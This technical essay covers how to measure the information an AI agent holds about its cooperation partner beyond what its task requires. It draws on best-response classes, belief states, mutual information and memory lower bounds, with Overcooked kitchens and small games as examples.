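# Measuring how much an agent knows about a partner beyond what its task requires

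## The question and the tools needed to ask it

An AI agent learns about the partner it works with, which may be another AI agent, a scripted teammate in a simulation or a human user. In Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers use to test cooperation, two chefs make and deliver soups together, and a chef that learns how slow its teammate is can plan around that. The same chef may also remember that its teammate tends to wait by the sink, which may not affect how many soups they deliver. We therefore need to measure both how much the agent knows about its partner and how much of that knowledge the task required.

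Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how agents can work well together, mostly want agents to learn more about their partners. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, call such modelling a key requirement for collaboration where no coordination protocol exists. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports better teamwork among language-model agents that keep explicit profiles of one another's traits. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, want to know what an agent's internal state represents and whether the task explains why that information is there. Privacy is a reason to limit what agents learn. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that designers pursuing usefulness are tempted to store everything, which weakens privacy and users' ability to have data deleted.

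### Why a raw score does not settle it

Studies of partner knowledge often report an accuracy. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) measures how accurately a linear probe, a small predictor trained on an agent's hidden state, can recover a partner's speed or competence. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), the agent predicts the next state of the kitchen. The researchers infer which move the agent expected from the partner's change of position in that prediction, and use the share of correct predictions as a proxy for what the agent has learned about the partner.

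Suppose a probe for speed scores 90%. If nine partners in ten are fast, a predictor that always predicts "fast" also scores 90%, without using any information from the agent. The partner may also be in view, so that the probe picks up only what the agent currently sees, not what it remembers. Predicting actions has a similar problem, because any chef holding an onion beside an empty pot will probably put it in.

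Careful comparisons can deal with some of this. The 2025 study compares its agents with three baselines, including a network without memory. But even with good baselines, 90% accuracy doesn't show how much the task required the agent to know. An agent with that accuracy may know less than it needs to if the best way to play depends heavily on the partner's speed, while everything it knows about speed is extra if the best way to play is the same with fast and slow partners. Measuring accuracy more carefully can't distinguish these cases, because it is the same in both.

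### Agents, partners and best responses

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed so far. A *partner trait* is a fixed property of the partner, such as its speed, preferred side or age, and the designer may or may not disclose it to the agent. Treating traits as fixed is a simplification. Albrecht and Stone note that early modelling methods assumed unchanging behaviour to avoid the complexity of tracking changes, and that more methods now allow the other party to adapt. A fixed trait is still the sensible place to start, because a question about it has the same right answer throughout an interaction.

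*Memory* means everything the agent carries from past interaction to its next action. In a recurrent network this is the hidden state, and in a language-model agent it is the context window and any stored notes. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) write memory as a function of the history, $M_t = f(h_t)$, and let the policy depend on the history only through $M_t$. Two histories that leave the same memory therefore lead to the same action probabilities for the same goal, but an agent can also behave identically with two different memories. In Du's account of language-model agents, a separate reading step selects what reaches the policy, so a stored note about a user may never affect an action, though it still counts as something the agent holds.

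"Partner model" is a looser term. Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or its goal. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of paired language-model agents in a simulated household, uses "partner modelling" for whatever an agent represents about its partner, from reacting to the partner's observed state to anticipating its next move. An agent's memory can contain information about a partner's trait without any component that looks like a model, so we need to measure the information itself.

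A *best response* is a policy that earns the most reward possible against a given partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, define it as a set, because several policies may tie:

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} R(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is the partner's, and $R$ is the expected total reward when the two play together. The paper's example is a driver who must know which side of the road other people drive on but doesn't need to know where they are going. The paper calls partners strategically equivalent if they have the same set of best responses.

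### A partner with a side and a colour

Most of the arithmetic uses a very small game. Each partner has a fixed side, left or right, and a fixed colour, red or blue. All four combinations are equally likely. In each round, the agent picks a side before seeing the partner and earns a reward if the two sides match, regardless of the partner's colour.

One bit is needed and two are available.

### The belief state

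Before the first round, the agent cannot see which partner it has drawn. The standard model for acting under this kind of uncertainty is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward, and a set of observations, with the probability $\Pr(o \mid a, s')$ of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The agent receives the observation $o$ but never the state. The latest observation alone is generally not enough to act on, so the agent would have to consult its entire record of actions and observations, which grows with every step.

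Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, lay out the usual remedy. The agent replaces the record with a *belief state*, which is the probability it should assign to each possible state given that record:

$$b(s) = \Pr(s \mid b^0, h_t)$$

where $b^0$ is the starting distribution. The agent does not need to keep the old record in order to update the belief. After action $a$ and observation $o$,

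$$b'(s') = \frac{1}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}\,\Pr(o \mid a, s') \sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for what the action changed, the factor before it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the fraction rescales the result so that the probabilities add to one. The partner's side is a fixed trait, so only the last two steps affect the belief about it. Suppose the agent only glimpses the partner after each round, and each glimpse independently has a nine in ten chance of showing the correct side. The belief in "left" starts at 0.5. One glimpse of the partner on the left raises it to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. If the second glimpse shows the partner on the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

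An agent that acts on its belief state can earn as much reward as one that acts on the full record. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits this result to Åström (1965).

Partners fit into the same framework. Oliehoek and colleagues show that once the partner's policy is fixed, the two-player problem becomes a POMDP for the agent alone, and its solution is a best response. But the hidden state becomes much larger, because it now includes everything the partner has seen and done. They compare this to carrying a table with somebody and having to reason about the inner workings of that person's brain. In another of their examples, a waiter may need to understand only how long the cook will take, not how the cook prepares the food.

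A full belief state is enough for acting well, but it covers everything the agent cannot see, whether or not it affects reward. An ideal reasoner in the side-and-colour game would track the colour too. A belief state therefore does not, without further work, define what the task requires.

### Counting in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity is. For a variable $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$,

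$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

The partner in the example has four equally likely forms, so its entropy is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Unequal odds lower the entropy. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes a race between eight horses whose chances of winning range from 1/2 down to 1/64. The entropy of the result is 2 bits, compared with 3 bits if the horses were evenly matched. Any count of bits about a partner therefore depends on the population the partner comes from. If nine partners in ten kept left, the entropy of the side would be about 0.47 bits instead of 1.

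*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. A glimpse that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about a left-or-right partner, so it carries 0.53 bits. The predictor that always answers "fast" is also right 90% of the time in a population where 90% are fast, but it carries 0 bits. This is one reason to prefer bits to accuracy.

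The subtraction works for a trait with two values and a neural network's hidden state, even though the hidden state is a list of real numbers whose own entropy may not be finite. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026), a paper on communication theory, states that the variable after the bar need not have finite entropy, because the formula only averages the probabilities of the variable before it.

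Bédard proves the data processing inequality: no processing of $Y$, random or deterministic, can increase its mutual information with $X$. An agent computes its memory from its history, so the memory cannot contain more information about the partner than the history did.

*Conditional mutual information* is the number of bits one variable adds about another for somebody who already has a third:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z)$$

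After one glimpse of the partner, a second equally reliable glimpse adds only about 0.21 bits about the side, because much of what it shows is already known. This conditional information can never be negative, and as *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) notes, it can never exceed the remaining uncertainty. It can, however, be larger than the unconditional information. If someone tosses two fair coins and writes down only whether they match, the note carries 0 bits about the first coin on its own, but 1 bit for anyone who has seen the second coin.

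A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the data that loses nothing relevant to a stated purpose. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, give the condition in terms of mutual information. A summary $T(X)$ of data $X$ is sufficient for a target $Y$ when

$$I(T(X);Y) = I(X;Y)$$

Two glimpses of the partner have four possible outcomes and together give about 0.74 bits of information about the side. The number of times the partner appeared on the left has only three possible values and gives the same 0.74 bits, so the agent can forget the order of the glimpses.

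Keeping the whole record would also have been sufficient, and Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun point out that the definition allows this kind of copying. A *minimal* sufficient statistic must also be computable from every other sufficient statistic, as the count of left sightings is. An agent whose memory is sufficient may store only the minimum or the whole record, and its rewards need not differ. Sufficiency also depends on the target. A summary that omits the colour is sufficient for earning the reward but useless for distinguishing the partner from others.

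### The parts of the measurement

The first step is to decide which differences between partners matter to the task. In the side-and-colour game, the rules specify this. In a kitchen with two cooks, the researcher has to work it out, and the natural way is to compare the agent's best responses to different partners.

What the task requires an agent to know about its partner depends on which policy is used as the standard, called the *reference policy*. *Necessary partner information* is the information about the partner that the reference policy needs, so it is undefined until someone chooses that policy. For example, a reference policy that must match the partner's side every time needs the full bit, while one that may sometimes miss could need less.

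*Surplus partner information* is what the agent's memory holds about the partner beyond what its task requires. It is expressed as conditional mutual information.

Estimation comes last and presents most of the practical difficulties. Researchers can't read the required probabilities directly off a large network, so they estimate them indirectly. They train probes, build comparison agents that receive either no information about the partner or all of it, and plant random facts that the task never uses to check whether the agent retains them. The data processing inequality also applies to probes. A probe's output is computed from the memory, so, sampling error aside, it can't carry more information about a trait than the memory does, and it may carry less. Failing to find information about a trait with a probe is therefore only weak evidence that the memory contains none.

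## How best responses separate relevant from irrelevant partner differences

Lauffer and colleagues base their account of what an agent needs to know on strategic equivalence. Two partners are strategically equivalent if the set of best responses to each is the same. They describe an agent's knowledge as the set of partner policies it has not yet ruled out. This set contains every policy if the agent knows nothing about its partner, and only one if it knows the partner's policy exactly.

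They call a set of partner policies *strategically unambiguous* if every policy in it has the same set of best responses, and *strategically ambiguous* otherwise. In the side-and-colour game, a set of red and blue partners who all keep left is unambiguous, because going left is best against each of them. Adding a partner who keeps right makes it ambiguous. A set with only red partners who keep left is also unambiguous, but an agent that has narrowed its partner down to this set knows more than it needs, since it would still know to go left if the set included blue partners who keep left. An unambiguous set *contains no irrelevant information* if adding any policy from outside it would make it ambiguous.

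In symbols, strategic equivalence for agent $i$ is

$$\pi_{-i} \sim_i \pi'_{-i} \iff \mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \mathrm{BR}_i(\pi'_{-i})$$

This relation divides all partner policies into classes. Each class is a *preimage* of the best-response map, meaning all the partner policies that have the same set of best responses. Lauffer and colleagues prove that these classes are exactly the unambiguous sets with no irrelevant information.

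The class of all policies whose best-response set is $S$ is unambiguous because its members share that set. Any policy outside the class has a different best-response set, so adding one creates ambiguity, which means the class contains no irrelevant information. Conversely, suppose an unambiguous set contains no irrelevant information, and let $S$ be the best-response set its members share. If the set lacked some policy whose best-response set is also $S$, adding that policy would create no ambiguity, which contradicts the assumption. The set must therefore be the whole class. Once the game and the possible partners are fixed, there is only one such division.

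### Three classes in a small game

The paper illustrates this with a game in which the agent picks a row, the partner picks a column, and both receive the number shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the partner plays C, D and E with probabilities $c$, $d$ and $e$. The agent's expected payoffs are

$$R(A) = c + e, \qquad R(B) = d = 1 - (c + e)$$

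A is the only best response when $c + e$ is above one half, and B is the only one when it is below. At exactly one half, A and B earn the same, so any mixture of them is also a best response. There are therefore three best-response sets and three classes. If the partner plays only C and E, then $c + e = 1$, so A earns 1 and B earns 0 regardless of how often the partner plays each. All such partners are in the same class, along with every other partner who plays D less than half the time.

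If the partner always repeats one action, and C, D and E are equally likely, identifying the partner takes 1.58 bits and identifying its class takes 0.92 bits. The remaining 0.67 bits distinguish C from E and don't help the agent choose a row.

The class of ties complicates this, because an agent facing such a partner can just play A. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a coverage set as a set of policies that includes at least one best response to every possible teammate. A and B form a coverage set for this game, although it has three classes. Strategic equivalence therefore captures what an agent must know to list all its best responses, which can be more than it must know to pick one.

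Grouping partners by their full set of best responses can produce far more classes than the number of policies needed to respond best to all of them. Lauffer and colleagues describe a game in which two players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If a partner randomises evenly over some of the actions, exactly those actions are best responses. With ten actions, this gives 1,023 classes, but ten policies are enough to include a best response to every partner. If the researcher merged the classes that arise from ties, a tied partner could fit in more than one of the remaining classes, and the researcher would have to choose between them. Comparing whole sets of best responses avoids that choice.

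### Acting and forecasting

A is the best response both to a partner who always plays C and to one who plays C 60% of the time and D 40% of the time, but it earns 1 with the first and 0.6 with the second. Lauffer and colleagues define a finer *valued* relation, under which two partners are equivalent only if the same responses are best with both and each of those responses earns the same with both.

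An agent needs to know about this difference to predict the pair's score, but not to pick a row. Predicting the score can require far more knowledge. When partners may randomise, there are still finitely many ordinary classes, but the class for which A is the only best response splits into infinitely many valued classes, one for every value of $c + e$ above one half.

Sometimes an agent has to forecast in order to act. Suppose the agent can first choose between playing the game and working alone for a guaranteed payoff of 0.8. It should join the partner who always plays C and decline the other, even though A is the best row with both. In this longer game, the ordinary relation already separates the two partners, because the agent's payoff with each one affects its first move.

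### Working backwards through longer games

For a game with one decision, we can easily compute the classes by listing the partner's pure policies (those that never randomise), finding the best responses to each, and grouping the policies that have the same best responses. In a longer game, a policy prescribes an action after every possible history, so the list quickly becomes unmanageable.

Lauffer and colleagues avoid the full list by working backwards. Let $Q^*(\pi_{-i}, h, a)$ be the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then plays as well as possible against partner policy $\pi_{-i}$. They prove that two partner policies belong to the same valued class after history $h$ exactly when two conditions hold:

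- The same actions maximise $Q^*$ against both policies, and the maximum is the same.
- After each of those actions, and each observation that could follow, the two policies again belong to the same valued class.

At the last step, the algorithm compares only immediate payoffs because there is no future to consider. One step earlier, it combines each action the partner might take now with each class the partner might fall into next, works out the agent's best actions and their value for each combination, and groups the combinations that have the same best actions and value. The algorithm needs the valued classes even if the researcher only cares about actions, because the agent's best action now depends on how much it can earn later.

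The algorithm stores its results as a directed graph. Each node represents one class at one point in the game. It records the partner's possible current actions, the agent's best actions and their value, and links to the nodes that continue the class at the next step. A class for the whole game consists of a starting node and every node reachable from it. In the paper's two-step example, the first pair of actions leads to one of two final states, where a second pair determines the payoff. Suppose the partner will play *a* in one final state and *b* in the other. The agent can earn 1 in either state by matching the partner's action, so both of the agent's first actions are best responses.

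If both players see everything, each node can stand for a state of the game, because the best way to continue doesn't depend on how the players got there. If they don't, the algorithm needs separate nodes for different histories, which takes much more computation. It saves work by letting one policy stand for each later class. By comparison, an earlier method for finding best-response policies (Szer and Charpillet, 2006) exceeded a 30-minute limit on anything longer than two steps. But the new algorithm still goes through every earlier sequence of joint actions, even in a deterministic game. Two cooks with three actions each can produce 531,441 different sequences in six steps. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that complex tasks will need approximations.

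### What small kitchens require

They computed the classes for several miniature versions of Overcooked and for a signalling game.

| Task | Steps | Classes | What separates the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in, cooks see each other | 7 | 2 | who fetches which vegetable |
| Locked-in, view blocked | 7 | 6 | who fetches which vegetable, and when |
| Schelling | 8 | 2 | who takes the useful central tile first |
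| Cramped | 9 | 2 | who collects the onions first |
| Coordination Ring | 11 | 1 | nothing |
| Signalling game | one signal, one guess | 3 | what the signal means, or that the guesser ignores it |

In Locked-in, one cook must put a tomato in the pot and the other must add an onion exactly one step later. Cooks who can see each other can wait and see which vegetable the other picks up. When the pot blocks their view, they must know beforehand both their roles and whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6. If the classes were equally likely, the knowledge required would rise from 1 bit to 2.58 bits, although the recipe is the same. What an agent needs to know about its partner therefore depends on what it can see during the task.

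The most surprising case is Coordination Ring, where two cooks share a narrow path around a central island. The computation gives a single class, so neither cook needs to know anything about the other's policy in advance, even though they seem to need an agreement about directions, vegetables and pots. Each cook still has to watch its partner, because its best response is a policy that adapts to what the partner does. In other tasks with a single class, an agent may also need memory, since the best response may depend on remembering where a partner went after it moved out of sight.

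Later experiments support part of this. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately, each with a copy of itself as partner. One of their kitchens is Coordination Ring, though the task there is to deliver whole dishes. Agents there scored 214 on average with their training partner and only 96 with each other, so they seemed to need a lot of knowledge about their partners. The researchers then trained new agents the same way, but started episodes from situations that had arisen when different agents played together. Scores between separately trained agents rose to 198, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners fell from 118 to 71. In another kitchen, Forced Coordination, the gap fell from 61 to 8.

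Much of the original failure thus came from unfamiliar situations, which an agent can learn to handle without knowing anything about its particular partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude that such failures result largely from poor state coverage. This explanation fits Forced Coordination better than the ring, where a substantial gap of 71 remains. A lower score with strangers does not by itself show that the task requires knowledge about partners.

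### Small payoffs, missing partners and uncertain agents

Strategic equivalence depends on exact optimality, so tiny payoff differences can split a class. Suppose the small game had a third row, F, which earns 0.999 against C, 0 against D and 1.001 against E. A would then be the only best response to C, and F the only best response to E. The three equally likely partners would fall into three classes, and the class would carry 1.58 bits instead of 0.92. Yet an agent that ignored the new distinction between C and E would lose at most 0.001 per round.

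Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, had already grouped partners by how much mistaking one for another would reduce the agent's reward. In their simulated classroom, a bully decides whether to pick on another student and has to anticipate how the teacher will react. The bully starts with 66 possible teachers, who differ in how much they care about each of three students. Merging teachers who would behave identically leaves 4 or 5. Also merging teachers whenever mistaking one for the other would not reduce the bully's reward leaves between 2 and 4. This second test needs only one good response, so ties between responses don't inflate the count. For 7 of the 66 types of bully, accepting a 10% loss made it unnecessary to distinguish teachers at all. Lauffer and colleagues leave near-optimal responses to future work, and Tanwisuth and Goodman (2025) propose a graded version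 of their relation in an unpublished draft, *A Unified Theory of Strategic Representations*.

The classes also depend on which partners the researcher includes. The kitchen counts cover only partners who play sensibly. For Schelling, Cramped and Coordination Ring, this means policies from equilibria that remain optimal after a mistake. A partner who blocks the path for no reason is outside that set, and so are many human beginners. In an experiment with scripted teammates, the researcher knows the full set, but with human users, any count of classes depends on a guess about who the partners might be. The computations also leave out partners who randomise, and they cover only games in which both players receive the same reward. Lauffer and colleagues added these restrictions to keep the computation manageable, but the definitions apply more widely.

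A more serious limitation is that knowing the class is enough only for an agent that is sure of it. Suppose the agent believes that its partner plays D with probability 0.8. In the original game, B earns 0.8 on average and A earns 0.2, so the agent should play B. If the payoff for A against C rises from 1 to 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, A is still the only best response to C and to E, and B is still the only one to D, so the three partners stay in the same classes. But if the other 20% of the agent's belief is on C, A now earns 2 on average and the agent should switch to A. If it is on E, A still earns 0.2 and the agent should stay with B. The difference between C and E therefore affects what this agent should do, although it would not matter if the agent knew its partner's class.

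The valued relation separates C from E here, but it doesn't solve the problem in general because it tracks what the best response earns and ignores how much less the other actions earn. If B earned 9.5 against C, the best response to C would still be A and would still earn 10, but the agent that puts 20% on C should now play B, which averages 2.7. An uncertain agent needs the probabilities of its possible partners and the payoff differences between its own actions. A separate notion in game theory, strategic equivalence, concerns those differences. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025), following Monderer and Shapley (1996), calls two utility functions strategically equivalent if their difference does not depend on the player's own action. For instance, adding 5 to both of the agent's payoffs against C changes its forecast without changing its choice.

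### Summarising a partner by its influence

An older line of work groups partners by how they affect the agent's surroundings. In *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs*, Witwicki and Durfee (2010) study teams whose members mostly work independently, modeled as Dec-POMDPs (POMDPs with several agents). In one example, a planetary rover prepares a site that another rover may visit. The first rover has many possible policies, but it can only finish the preparation at time 4. The second rover can therefore summarize the first rover's policy with one number, the probability that the site is ready at time 4. If the first rover could finish at any time, the second would need a probability for each time. The size of the summary depends on how closely the two tasks interact, not on how complicated the partner is.

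Oliehoek and colleagues extend this to a much broader class of problems. Their summary gives the probabilities of the outside events that directly affect the agent's part of the task, given whatever the agent must remember to predict them. They prove that the agent can compute an exact best response from this summary and a model of its own part of the task, but warn that working out the probabilities is hard in general.

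Two partners with the same influence leave the agent with the same decision problem, so they have the same best responses, but partners with different influences can share best responses too. Suppose visiting the site earns 1 if it is ready and 0 if it isn't, while another site always earns 0.5. The second rover should visit the first site whether the probability that it is ready is 0.6 or 0.9. If the probability is 0.1 or 0.3, the rover should go to the other site and earns 0.5 either way, so those two partners are equivalent even under the valued relation. Witwicki and Durfee found that such fine distinctions often matter little. In tests with four agents, searching over probabilities in steps of 0.1 reduced the team's reward by about 1%. Influence preserves everything the agent needs to predict its own part of the task, which can be more than it needs to act well. A researcher who counts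 all of it as necessary may therefore underestimate the surplus.

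## What a near-optimal agent must remember

A belief state is enough for acting well, but it can include things the agent never needs, such as the partner's colour. Nayebi (2026) similarly notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the classical results in control theory show that an optimal controller can run on belief states, not that it must. A lower bound on necessary partner information therefore requires an argument that starts from good performance and derives what the agent must remember.

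### From regulators to world models

Conant and Ashby (1970) made the classic attempt in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Their regulator responds to events in a system and tries to make the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that their entropy is as low as possible. If its responses to the same state of the system led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the outcome that was already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator wouldn't be optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can always use the same response without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator's response is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call that function a model.

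This is a generous use of the word "model", since the function can be constant, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. An agent whose partners all keep left could go left every time without observing anything, and it would still count as a model of them. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but their model is an interpretation applied by an outside observer, and it too may be trivial. Conant and Ashby also concede that some equally good regulators are not models, and dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. An agent with surplus information about its partner may be such a regulator.

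*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repairs the argument by giving the agent its data in two stages. The agent decides what to keep from the first stage before the second reveals which "game" it has to play. Suppose that, for any two different beliefs the first stage could justify, the best play differs in at least one possible game. An optimal agent must then store something different for each belief, which gives a lower bound on what it remembers. Wentworth also assumes that the agent stores as little as possible, and concludes that its memory holds only the belief. This second step assumes that there is no surplus, so it can't be used to test whether there is any.

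Richens and colleagues ask instead what an agent's choices reveal about its environment. Their agent accepts goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals, and its chance of success is never less than $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They offer it a choice between two incompatible goals, such as making a certain transition happen at most $k$ times in a series of attempts, or more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the agent switches shows roughly how likely the transition is. If its true probability is $P$, the estimate is off by at most

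$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition has probability one half, the choices of an agent that is optimal on goals made up of 51 sub-goals reveal that probability to within 0.1. But an agent can provably be optimal on goals that concern only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, give a similar result in bits. If every table of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy for an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions carries exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions this is 20 bits, although describing the table exactly would take infinitely many. Each possible policy is best in an equal share of the environments, so learning which one is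 best narrows the environment down to that share. As with best-response classes, the optimal policy reveals only differences between environments that change the best action.

These two results concern information in the policy, and both assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption from the result of Richens and colleagues, but still recovers a model of the environment from the policy. But partners change from one episode to the next, while a trained agent's policy stays the same. The policy can encode what partners are usually like, but whatever the agent knows about its current partner, beyond what it can see at that moment, must be in its memory.

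### Two domains and one fork

Yamin and colleagues prove a result about memory. Their agent enters one of several *domains*, which differ in what its actions do, without being told which. Two domains are *control-equivalent* if, for every goal and state, the same actions come within a chosen tolerance of the best. Control equivalence is close to strategic equivalence, but it ignores small payoff differences.

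Two domains that are not control-equivalent may still require no memory. If actions *a* and *b* are good in one domain and *b* and *c* in the other, the agent can always choose *b*. The theorem therefore needs stronger conditions:

- In both domains, every policy close enough to optimal reaches a certain state, the *bottleneck*, with probability at least $\rho$ at a given time $t$, which may differ between the domains.
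- In that state, no action is good in both domains, and every good action is worth at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ more than every other action.

Suppose the agent's expected reward is within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the best possible for every goal and in every domain. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and for each domain define

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}$$

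Yamin and colleagues prove that when the agent reaches the bottleneck, the distributions of its memory in the two domains are at least $1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2$ apart in *total variation distance*. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any one event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The proof first bounds the probability $w$ that the agent picks a bad action at the bottleneck. The agent gets there with probability at least $\rho$, and each bad choice loses at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$, discounted by $\gamma^t$. Its expected loss is then at least $\rho\,\gamma^t \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}\, w$. This loss can't exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, so $w$ is at most $\eta$.

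In the first domain, the agent therefore takes a good action with probability at least $1-\eta_1$. The actions that are good in the first domain are all bad in the second, so the agent takes one of them there with probability at most $\eta_2$. The goal and the visible state are the same in both domains, and the policy depends on the past only through memory, so this behavioural gap of at least $1-\eta_1-\eta_2$ requires a gap at least as large between the memory distributions.

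### The gridworld test

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down. The agent knows which end to reach, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent finds out only by trying them at the fork. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times and measured how often it reached the right end. They also trained a linear probe to predict from the agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped.

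| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit to fork | Probe accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Last three observations and two actions | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees states and own actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | – | – |

Committing to a random arm would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did worse because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. A recurrent agent that was told the domain also scored only 0.78, so missing information doesn't explain every failure. Recurrent agents seem to have been harder to train.

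The probe results show that the agent's memory differs between the two domains once it has had a chance to tell them apart. They don't test the size of the bound, because no agent in ForkWorld can meet the theorem's condition. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each domain, which in effect knows the domain from the start. On the first visit to the fork, a real agent has no evidence about the controls, so its memory can't differ between the domains. The theorem therefore implies that it loses too much reward to count as near-optimal. Later visits don't qualify either, because the best policy has no reason to return to the fork.

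Yamin and colleagues' second theorem shows that if the value of each action for a rich enough set of extra goals can be predicted from an agent's memory, then a decoder can approximately recover the domain's dynamics from that memory. At the fork, such a decoder predicted the next position wrongly 17% of the time for the first recurrent agent, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored the agent's memory. But the theorem assumes something about what the memory contains, so it can't serve as a lower bound derived from performance.

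### A partner as the hidden domain

Yamin and colleagues write about environments, and we apply their theorem to partners. If a partner follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state the agent can see, the agent can treat the partner as part of the environment, so two such partners count as two domains. The reward must also depend on what happens and not directly on who the partner is. The theorem doesn't cover a partner that learns during the episode, or acts on something the agent can't see, unless the visible state captures whatever drives its behaviour.

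The bottleneck must also look the same with both partners, because an agent that can see which side its partner is on can choose correctly without remembering anything. And the two partners must require different actions. A red partner and a blue partner who both keep left require the same action, so the theorem puts no lower bound on what the agent remembers about colour.

The points an agent loses while learning about its partner can make the bound useless. In the side-and-colour game, an agent with no advance information guesses in the first round and loses half a point on average. The theorem gives a bound above zero only if the total shortfall is less than half a point, so it doesn't give one here, even for an agent that plays perfectly from the second round on.

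A researcher who can watch the agent's choices can avoid this by skipping the first step of the proof, because the second step uses only the error rates at the moment of choice. If by the fifth round the agent picks the correct side 95% of the time with each kind of partner, its memory distributions at that point must differ by at least 0.9, however much it lost earlier.

### From distance to bits

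Suppose an agent and its partner work in a kitchen where the partner always restocks either the left or the right counter. The agent sees the partner at work early on. Later it reaches a doorway, with the partner out of sight, and must choose a counter. It reaches the doorway with probability 0.9, the discount factor up to that time is 0.9, and the correct counter is worth 1 more than the wrong one. Its expected reward is within 0.1 of the best possible with either partner. Then

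$$\eta = \frac{0.1}{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.123$$

and the memory distributions differ by at least $1 - 2 \times 0.123 \approx 0.753$.

Fano's inequality turns this into bits. It limits how uncertain someone can be about a quantity that they can guess with a low error rate. For a partner $\Theta$ with $k$ possible values, and a guess based on memory $M$ that is wrong with probability $p$,

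$$H(\Theta \mid M) \le h(p) + p \log_2(k-1)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. Researchers mostly use the inequality to prove that some estimate must fail because the data carry too little information, and Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, survey results of that kind. Here we use it in reverse, to infer information from success.

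If the two partners are equally likely among the episodes that reach the doorway, the best guess from memory is wrong at most $(1-0.753)/2 \approx 0.123$ of the time. With $k=2$ the last term vanishes, and $h(0.123)$ is about 0.54. The memory therefore carries at least about 0.46 bits about which partner the agent has. The bound falls quickly as the agent gets worse:

| Shortfall in reward | Minimum distance between memory distributions | Minimum information about the partner (bits) |
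|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.877 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.753 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.506 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.259 | 0.05 |

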